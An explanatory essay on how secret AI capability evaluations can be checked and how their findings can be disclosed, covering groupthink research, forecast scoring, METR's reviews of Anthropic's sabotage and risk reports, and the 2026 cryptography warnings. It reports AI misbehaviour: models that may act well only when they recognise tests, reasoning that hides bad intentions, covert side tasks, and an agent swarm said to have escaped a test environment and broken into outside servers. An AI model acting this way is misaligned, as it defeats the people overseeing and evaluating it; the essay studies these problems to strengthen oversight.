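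The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggests undue influence but doesn't prove it. The wording became much firmer between December 2000, when the agencies wrote "we believe" that Iraq had chemical agent, and 2002, when they wrote that it "has" chemical weapons.

The timing also counts against pressure as the main cause. The agencies had believed since the 1990s that Iraq probably kept some chemical weapons, and they had already raised their assessment of its biological programme in 2000, before President Bush took office. Pressure might explain why they dropped their hedges in 2002, but not why they held the belief. Officials' use of the estimate is a separate matter. In later reports, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, the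 committee concluded that the administration had made significant claims the intelligence did not support.

Pressure and groupthink are also hard to separate, because people can adjust to a leader's known preference without being asked. Testers at an AI company know that their employer wants to release the model, so they could stop looking once a score is below the threshold, even if nobody told them to lower it.

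### When less communication helps

If groups go wrong because their members influence one another, keeping the members apart might help. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found some support for this in computer simulations, described in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007).

1. A group of scientists can use an old method, whose success rate they know, or a new one that might be better. Each starts with a random degree of belief in the new method.
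2. Each scientist uses whichever method they currently think is better.
3. They share their results with the colleagues they are linked to.
4. Everyone revises their beliefs in the light of the results they have seen, and the process repeats from step 2.

Scientists learn about the new method only when somebody uses it. If the method is better but has an unlucky start, and everyone sees those early results at once, everyone may give up on it, and nobody will then produce the evidence that would change their minds. If each scientist hears from only a few others, someone is more likely to keep trying it long enough to find out that it works. Zollman found that communities with fewer links could be more reliable, but took longer to settle on an answer.

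These simulated scientists are honest and have no wish to conform, yet they can all reach the same wrong answer just by sharing results and reasoning sensibly about them. AI testers could make the same mistake if a promising method for drawing out a model's abilities fails its first few trials and every team hears about it.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with different settings and found that the benefit of cutting links was not robust. It appears in a narrow range where learning is hard, with few scientists, few trials and methods that are almost equally good. Elsewhere, cutting links mostly slows learning. In a preprint of the paper, they call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". A small secret team testing for a rare ability might be within the narrow range, but it would have trouble knowing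 this in advance, and it could leave that range by running more trials.

In Zollman's sparse networks, news still reaches everyone eventually through intermediate colleagues, so his results do not support compartments that never share anything. Suppose each of two teams has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly abandoning a good method. If they work independently and then compare results, both will have abandoned it only 9 per cent of the time, and otherwise a team that kept it can show the other that it works. If they never compare results, each team has a 30 per cent chance of staying wrong, and the chance that at least one does is 51 per cent. An AI developer that wants the benefit of separation should therefore, before work starts, set a date for the teams to exchange their full results.

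### Devil's advocates

A manager who worries about too much agreement can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. The real dissenters did more to make others think in new ways. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to come up with more arguments for what they already believed.

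Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues found a similar difference in 2002, using groups of three managers and employees. Groups that agreed from the start mostly looked for information that supported their choice. Including someone who actually preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In a later experiment, they divided up the facts so that no member could identify the best option alone, much as compartmentalization does. Groups whose members disagreed at first were more likely to find the best option, even when nobody had initially favoured it. These were short exercises with nobody's career at stake, so the effects in a secret laboratory could be larger or smaller.

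The Iraq case fits these findings. The CIA asked outside contractors to analyse the aluminium tubes, but it gave them only its own information and they finished in a day. The Senate committee regarded this review as a symptom of groupthink, not a challenge to it. Meanwhile, people at the Energy Department disagreed with the CIA.

An AI company that wants a red team for a secret evaluation should look for staff who already doubt the result. It can find them by asking everyone for a private written opinion before the first meeting. It should also send the doubters' own words to whoever approves the release, because a summary by people who disagree with them may leave out their strongest points.

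### Scoring secret forecasts

A written opinion is more useful if someone later checks whether it was right. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for a secret Canadian government unit whose 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. From 2005 to 2011, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts, such as a one in ten chance that a country would start a war within six months. Experts from outside the unit later recorded the outcomes, which were clear for 1,514 forecasts.

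The analysts did very well, with forecasts on the right side of even odds 94 per cent of the time. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The analysts averaged 0.074, where lower is better. Someone who forecast every event at the overall rate at which events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The best-fitting correction raised a forecast of 7.5 out of 10 to 9.

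This is some of the best evidence that a small group working in secret can avoid serious shared error. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and often consulted other experts, which may have helped. However, they chose what to forecast, and about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague or too mixed in outcome to score cleanly. Nobody gave outsiders the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from skill and how much from easy questions. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) later found the same good accuracy and underconfidence in a larger collection of forecasts, for which they translated words such as "likely" into numbers.

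The unit removed the numbers before sending out its finished reports, much as Kennedy's advisers had done, so the officials who relied on the forecasts saw only words.

AI testers could record their predictions before running a test, but scoring them only on that test's result rewards those who share its blind spots. In the invented example, a model's maker would add safeguards if the model solved 50 of 100 break-in tasks, and it solved 41. Suppose one tester had given a 20 per cent chance that it would reach 50, and another had given 70 per cent. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.7² = 0.49. Then another team tries harder and gets the model to solve 63. If the question had been whether any team would reach 50 within six months, the scores would be 0.64 and 0.09, and the second tester would look better.

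Testers can also discuss a model without giving up their independence. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information were both associated with greater accuracy. In Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, said that team members could discuss their reasons but still submit anonymous forecasts, which "protects dissent". A junior tester who thinks the director is wrong could then submit a different estimate anonymously.

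Warning testers against overconfidence is a poor substitute for scoring their judgments. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that such warnings may make analysts hedge everything, which leaves decision-makers with less information. Scores would show whether a team is overconfident or underconfident.

It would take a while to learn much from these scores. The Canadian unit needed years to build its record, and an AI testing team may complete only a few dozen evaluations before the models change completely. But publishing the scores would reveal very little secret material. Mandel and Barnes published theirs, with a few edited examples, while the intelligence reports stayed private. A secret AI testing body could do the same, and outsiders who may never see its questions would learn how often its testers are wrong.

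## Who can check an AI evaluation that the public may not see?

For outsiders to learn whether a secret testing body's latest evaluation was sound, someone who didn't run the test has to examine it and report findings that the public has reason to believe. Published forecasting scores would not show this. Possible reviewers differ in what they may see and in who can punish them for unwelcome findings.

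| Checker | What it may see | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Another government body, such as CAISI or the British institute | Classified material, if its staff have clearances; models that developers agree to share | Its own government |
| Research centre under government contract | Classified material, in its own secure rooms | The department that pays it |
| Independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Its own board, though it needs the developer's goodwill |
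| Rival developer | Usually the model and little else | Its own shareholders |
| Legislature or inspector general | Documents and witnesses it can demand by law | Voters, or the agency's head and the legislature |

Legislatures and inspectors general (officials who audit an agency from inside) have the strongest legal powers to check an evaluation, but they tend to use them late. The Senate committee that criticized the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq published its findings the year after the invasion. An AI developer may release a model within weeks of testing it, so a checker needs access before the developer decides on release in order to affect that decision.

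### What a checker needs

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues classified what outside evaluators can get from a developer into access to the model, information about it, and time. Too little of any of these can make a dangerous model look safe. The researchers wanted to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

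An evaluator with black-box access can send the model requests and read its replies and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter the model's internal calculations. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of all possible requests, so they may miss an ability that appears only under an unusual prompt. In models with published weights, researchers have found harmful behaviour by altering the internals after ordinary prompting had missed it.

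Refusals are a simpler source of error. Suppose that in the invented example, the model's safety training made it refuse 12 of the 100 break-in tasks, and the evaluator marked all 12 as failures. A version without that training might solve 9 of them, which would raise the score from 41 to 50 and require the model's maker to add safeguards.

Missing information misleads evaluators in other ways. If they haven't seen the developer's standing instructions to the model, they can't tell whether the model was unable to answer a dangerous question or was following an instruction not to. The developer's staff may have built software that lets the model do far more, and an outsider might never think to ask for it. A developer can also report only the results it got with safeguards switched on, so readers learn little about what the model can do once somebody gets past them.

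The European code treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 got one week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but leaves little time to design new ones or rerun tests that broke. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had run the previous version, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. To do so, it would have needed more hard tasks, which take time to write.

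Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

They think companies could clearly already offer AL2. As of January, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another, since an evaluator who gets every internal document but only a week won't have time to read them.

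A hurried evaluator can also overestimate a model, but the shortfalls described here mostly lower the score, so their effects are likely to add up instead of cancelling out. A checker with the same limited access as the original testers may well repeat their mistake. Checking someone else's evaluation also requires the logs, the marking scheme and the decision rule. Charnock and colleagues put full internal reports and transcripts in their most generous category of disclosure.

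### The NSA's two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and apply it, which leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. Suppose the director sets the threshold at 50 when it should be 40. A model that scores 45 would wrongly be left uncovered, and the person best placed to notice the mistake would be the director who made it.

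The Federation wants the Pentagon to bring in assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. It suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

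An extra assessor would take time and money. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

The proposal deals better with the developers' influence than with the government's. The Pentagon pays these centres, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a centre that found that the threshold was badly set would be criticising its own customer. JASON, whose members had university careers to fall back on, has lost its Pentagon contract twice. If another department, or Congress directly, paid for a centre's AI work, the centre would risk less by reporting such a finding.

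Time could be a bigger problem than the Federation acknowledges. The government's 30 days with a model are about 21 working days. If the NSA spent three weeks on its own tests and then passed its results to an assessor, the assessor would have little more than a week. Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. He expects outside evaluators to save time because the government may be unable to keep up with the number of new models. An assessor would save time if it tested the model at the same time as the NSA. This would also give officials two separate measurements to compare, as the weapons laboratories' rival teams did with the W76 warhead.

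### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Nobody outside the government can yet describe a review of the NSA's AI tests. The nearest public counterpart to the weapons laboratories' review by people with security clearances is METR's review of the risk reports Anthropic writes about its own models. METR's staff read the unredacted versions under a confidentiality agreement.

The first of these reports argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also gave METR samples of test data and an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it expected to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

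Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out of its reasoning and act on it anyway. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who could only read the finished report would probably have missed this problem.

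Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess the redactions. METR considered how much the company had hidden, whether its stated reasons were true, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's own disagreements. METR approved the redactions overall but asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic added a description of it.

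METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident in its tests, because Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without writing anything that showed it. The published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR also disclosed two weaknesses in its own work. It had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers, and it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

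Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redacted passages. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and taught the public little, although it thought the company could have released part of one. METR again agreed that the risk was very low. Its two main objections were that the model might behave well only because it recognised the tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

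Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's review. In one reply, it admitted that an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems, and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. A reader of the public report probably could not have made either adjustment.

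Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) then published its reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. Readers can therefore see which faults Anthropic corrected only after METR pointed them out, which they could not have learned from the final review alone.

METR was harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The company relied mainly on a survey in which 16 of its staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

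Five of the 16 participants at first gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to support the conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research.

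METR had asked whether the company's evidence supported its claim, which GAO never did for the X-ray laser.

### More access, less published evidence

In autumn 2026 METR had much closer access to Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

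The public got this conclusion without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

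METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and the difference between them is a strong argument for outside review. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

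The public wording was literally accurate, so a reviewer checking only for false statements would have passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same access could have shown whether METR's interpretation was the natural one or one of several. This would have taken more of Anthropic's staff time, but competitors would have learned nothing more if the second evaluator had kept the same information confidential.

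### Rivals as checkers

In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried something like the weapons laboratories' cross-checks. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which limited wrong answers but made the models less useful.

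Each company could gain customers by making the other look bad, so Anthropic's praise of o3 is more persuasive than its criticism of GPT-4o. The exercise also checked models rather than secret evaluations. Neither company had to show its rival the logs and thresholds behind its own release decisions, the material a developer is most reluctant to share with a competitor.

The closest successor seems to be an exercise in which one outsider tested several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in public, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Competitors don't see one another's secrets this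 way, and METR can notice when one company has missed a problem that another has found. But if METR has a blind spot, it will have it at all four companies, while rivals with their own tests are less likely to share it.

### Permission to publish

METR's agreements with Anthropic have given the company varying control over what METR publishes. For the 2025 review, Anthropic could inspect the text before publication but changed nothing. For the two reviews in spring 2026, it could also veto publication. It didn't, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic still had a veto in October and again requested no redactions. They expected later agreements to have different terms, and METR has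 said it wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not veto them.

An unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, and outsiders can't measure how much. This is less of a worry here because METR published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic also let METR say publicly in the spring that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

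The short summaries that METR writes for Anthropic's model releases offer less protection. METR drafted the one on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers are told that Anthropic could make edits, but they can't compare the draft with the published version. Publishing both, as METR did in March, would solve this except where the edits removed secrets.

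Reviewers also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

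Korbak said that the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he got no further details. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

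Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company is entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules even against people whose work it values, and an employee can break such a rule with good intentions. Whoever was right, an employee who believes that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR will probably tell METR less in later reviews, and METR won't know what was withheld.

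A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, which employees may speak to the reviewer and about what, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement. In its 2025 review, METR could contact Anthropic's employees privately to ask for interviews. This protection is useful, but only one interview had taken place by the time METR published.

### Government evaluators inside companies

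Outside reviewers now work by invitation, but the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes it alongside two other major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none had become law by early December.

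A resident evaluator who had watched a model's training for months would not have to learn everything in the 20 days before release, and might see a test go wrong, as Segrè saw the tank at Oak Ridge. The company also couldn't withdraw the invitation after an awkward finding. But evaluators who work beside the people they inspect can come to share their assumptions, so the government would need to move its evaluators between companies. It would then have to stop them from carrying one company's methods to the next.

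The benefit to the public would depend largely on the rules about confidentiality and publication. If Congress made everything an evaluator learned a government secret, an official would control the findings instead of a company, and CAISI's experience in June suggests that this isn't always an improvement. A law could instead let companies ask the regulator to remove trade secrets and capability information, but require it to publish its conclusion, any dissent among its evaluators, and a description of what it removed. METR's agreements already provide for some of this.

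### What a sceptic should ask

A reader who can't see an evaluation can still examine whoever checked it. The checker's access is the easiest thing to establish. A good review states which version of the model the checker tested, for how many days, with which safeguards switched off, and what the developer refused to show. If a review leaves these out, the reader should assume the checker had poor access.

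A checker's independence depends partly on who pays it, but more on who could end its work after a bad result and whether that person would have to explain why. METR, for example, takes no payment from Anthropic but still needs its permission to enter the building. By this standard, the NSA is not independent when it applies its own threshold, and a centre that relies on Pentagon contracts is only partly independent.

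Competence is harder to judge from outside, and a list of qualifications doesn't help much. A checker demonstrates competence more convincingly by finding something the original testers missed, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic about training pressure. If a checker has never found a mistake, the work may be excellent or the checker may be unable to spot mistakes. Testing the checker with planted errors would help distinguish between these possibilities.

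Finally, readers should find out whether the checker has ever publicly said that a developer or an agency was wrong. They should also find out who could have changed or blocked the checker's text, and whether the checker was free to say so if they did. A favourable review is much more credible if the checker has publicly disagreed before.

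## How can lessons be shared without leaking the capability?

A trusted checker can tell the public that a secret evaluation was sound. Other testers need more detail to avoid repeating its mistakes, and people who defend computer networks need to know what to fix. Some of this information would also help an attacker, so an evaluator has to work out what each possible release would reveal.

### Five possible releases

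The evaluator in the invented example, whose model solved 41 of 100 break-in tasks, could release any of five things, listed from least to most revealing.

| Release | What other testers and the public learn | What a rival or criminal learns |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Somebody is checking for this ability | The evaluator thought the ability worth checking for |
| Pass or fail | Whether the maker had to add safeguards | Whether current models have the ability |
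| The score | How close the model came to the threshold | Which model is most worth stealing |
| The method | How to repeat and improve the test | How to get more out of their own model |
| The transcripts | Where the model went wrong and why | Working steps for 41 break-ins |

The order is only approximate, because some parts of the method reveal more than others. Grading rules usually give away less than a high score does, but a prompting trick that doubles the score may help a criminal more than most of the transcripts would.

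### Learning that something is possible

Even just confirming that a capability exists can give away information. Information theorists measure the information in a message by how unlikely the recipient thought it was: a message given probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a rival laboratory thought there was a 10 per cent chance that today's AI models could break a certain cipher. If it learned that one had done so, it would gain log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, slightly more than the results of three coin tosses.

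That is a tiny amount of information, but it could change what the rival does. Say a search for the method would cost $10 million and, if the method is within reach, would have a 60 per cent chance of finding it. Success would be worth $50 million. Before the announcement, the expected return is

0.1 × 0.6 × $50 million = $3 million,

so the search isn't worth starting. Afterwards it is 0.6 × $50 million, or $30 million, and the search is a bargain.

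The rival breaks even at a probability of one in three. A laboratory that already put the probability at 40 per cent would have started searching anyway, so it would learn 1.3 bits from the announcement without changing its decision. An evaluator deciding whether to announce a result therefore needs to guess what rivals already believe, and the most dangerous announcements are about abilities that rivals have wrongly dismissed.

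People can also draw conclusions from the existence of a review. In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed some cryptographers its findings about lattices, the mathematics behind the encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. A website then appeared for a Cryptography Incident Review Group, with a list of well-known cryptographers and a promise of a statement. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. When Anthropic published the findings on 30 November, the group found no practical break in any standard in use.

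The people who panicked were wrong, but they weren't being silly. Suppose they had put the chance of a serious break at 10 per cent, and thought a company would call in such a group 80 per cent of the time after a break and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. On seeing the group, they should have raised their estimate to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent.

An evaluator can keep a review from hinting at a capability by making the review routine. If cryptographers examine every new model, outsiders can't infer what a model can do from the fact that it is being examined. Evaluators also need to publish consistently, because readers who see only reassuring results will soon treat silence as bad news. A blanket halt on publication, like the one reported at CAISI, avoids that leak, but readers learn nothing.

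### The Smyth Report

The American government faced an extreme version of this problem in August 1945. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed its most valuable secret about the atomic bomb, that one could be built. Six days later the War Department released a book-length account of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. Groves had commissioned the report partly so that the people who worked for him would know they could discuss what was in it and nothing else.

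Groves and his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, gave Smyth written rules for what he could include. One allowed facts that competent scientists could work out from what they already knew and the news that the project had succeeded. Another allowed facts that a small group could discover in a college laboratory within about a year. Both rules were based on how much work a fact would save a rival, which is a better test than whether the fact concerned the bomb.

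Smyth wrote a lot about nuclear physics and the organisation of the project. He left out implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb, and gave little of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Citizens had enough information to argue about atomic energy, but an engineer trying to build a plant would still have had to solve most of the hard problems.

Deleting a sentence that had already been published seems to have backfired by drawing attention to it. The first printing mentioned that fission products could poison a reactor, meaning that they absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. This had been an unwelcome surprise at the plutonium plant. The government had the sentence removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published soon afterwards. The Soviet translation followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence, so somebody in Moscow had evidently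 compared the two.

It is unclear how much the report helped the Soviet Union, which was also getting much better information from Fuchs. But the rule about what scientists could deduce would work well for AI. Once a company has announced that its model can do something dangerous, it can ask how many weeks each sentence of its evaluation would save a competent team that has read the announcement.

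### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its lattice work, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director stated that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". Outsiders could not examine these discoveries. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. They were testing unreleased models at the time, partly to learn what the models could do.

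These were therefore results of safety evaluations, and the companies released little more than a "yes". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Knowing when each company started and finished might let a rival estimate how much work the search took and which model did it.

Defenders still got a clear instruction to replace their older encryption with the post-quantum standards of NIST, the government's standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI set an example by moving their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. By comparison, a presidential order in June had given organisations until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

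The instruction was a good way to share the lesson because a network manager can follow it without knowing what the weakness is. It also revealed less than most warnings would. Experts had been recommending the same change for years because of quantum computers, so the main new information was the urgency.

### Guessing the algorithm

The NSA also published more detailed guidance for the operators of classified and military networks. The agency listed several encryption methods to remove and suggested that some established methods might work as a temporary measure with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

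Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, analysed the guidance the same day. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA might be acceptable for a while. If he is right, he got close to the withheld fact by noticing what officials still allowed.

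He may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods was ever approved for those networks, so the NSA could simply have been enforcing its old rules. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well as elliptic curves. Shostack (2026) reports in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated from his strongest warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear". The companies' later statement didn't settle which reading was correct.

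Officials could have prevented this guessing by condemning every older method equally. But then operators whose equipment can't run the new standards would have had no stopgap, and some would have kept using the worst method because they had no reason to prefer another. Attackers can usually pick their first targets from any warning that helps people decide what to fix first.

### What nobody outside could check

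*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) lists the gaps that remained on 4 December. NIST had issued one short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards, but the statement named no affected algorithm and apparently didn't address the private discoveries. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and nobody without access to classified information could tell whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use.

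The most important missing fact is probably how much computation the attack takes. Cryptographers may call a cipher broken when an attack is only somewhat faster than trying every key, as with the weakened version of Skipjack. A much more serious attack might take a laptop an afternoon. Either would fit what the companies said, though their reassurance makes the laptop attack unlikely. A hospital deciding whether to replace working equipment next year or in 2030 needs to know roughly where the attack falls between these two.

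Outsiders also can't tell from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, each result supports the other, much like agreement between Livermore and Los Alamos. If they found two different weaknesses, neither finding confirms the other and there is more to fix.

The public got one outside opinion, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. He also thought it posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. His statement counts as some evidence, since British experts had little reason to endorse a mistaken American claim that would cost British companies money. But the public doesn't know what the NSA showed them or whether they repeated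 any of the work. A cryptographic proof might one day let a laboratory show that it has such a result without revealing its method.

By contrast, Anthropic published the lattice findings in full after showing them to outside reviewers. Cryptographers could immediately explain that nobody needed to panic, because the attack would take more computation than attacks already known. Publishing the method calmed people, but Anthropic could safely publish it only because the attack was impractical.

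### Two descriptions of one threat

Official statements on 2 December also seemed to disagree about how serious the discoveries were. The three agencies wrote that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA's own notice used the phrase "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two.

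The conflict is smaller than it looks. Passages quoted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) indicate that the NSA was describing the discoveries together with existing worries about quantum computers. A threat can also be significant without being immediate and widespread. The NSA was writing for people who may need to keep secrets for decades, and it warned them that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. An attack that becomes practical in 2032 is already a problem for these people, because it could expose messages they send today.

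Most readers could not make that distinction, and some had money at stake. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Its price fell by more than a quarter, from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to about $43,200 on Saturday afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. The companies' statement on Saturday lifted the price by about $1,400 within three minutes, but it soon lost the gain. Traders were apparently trying to infer a figure from the statement's qualitative wording.

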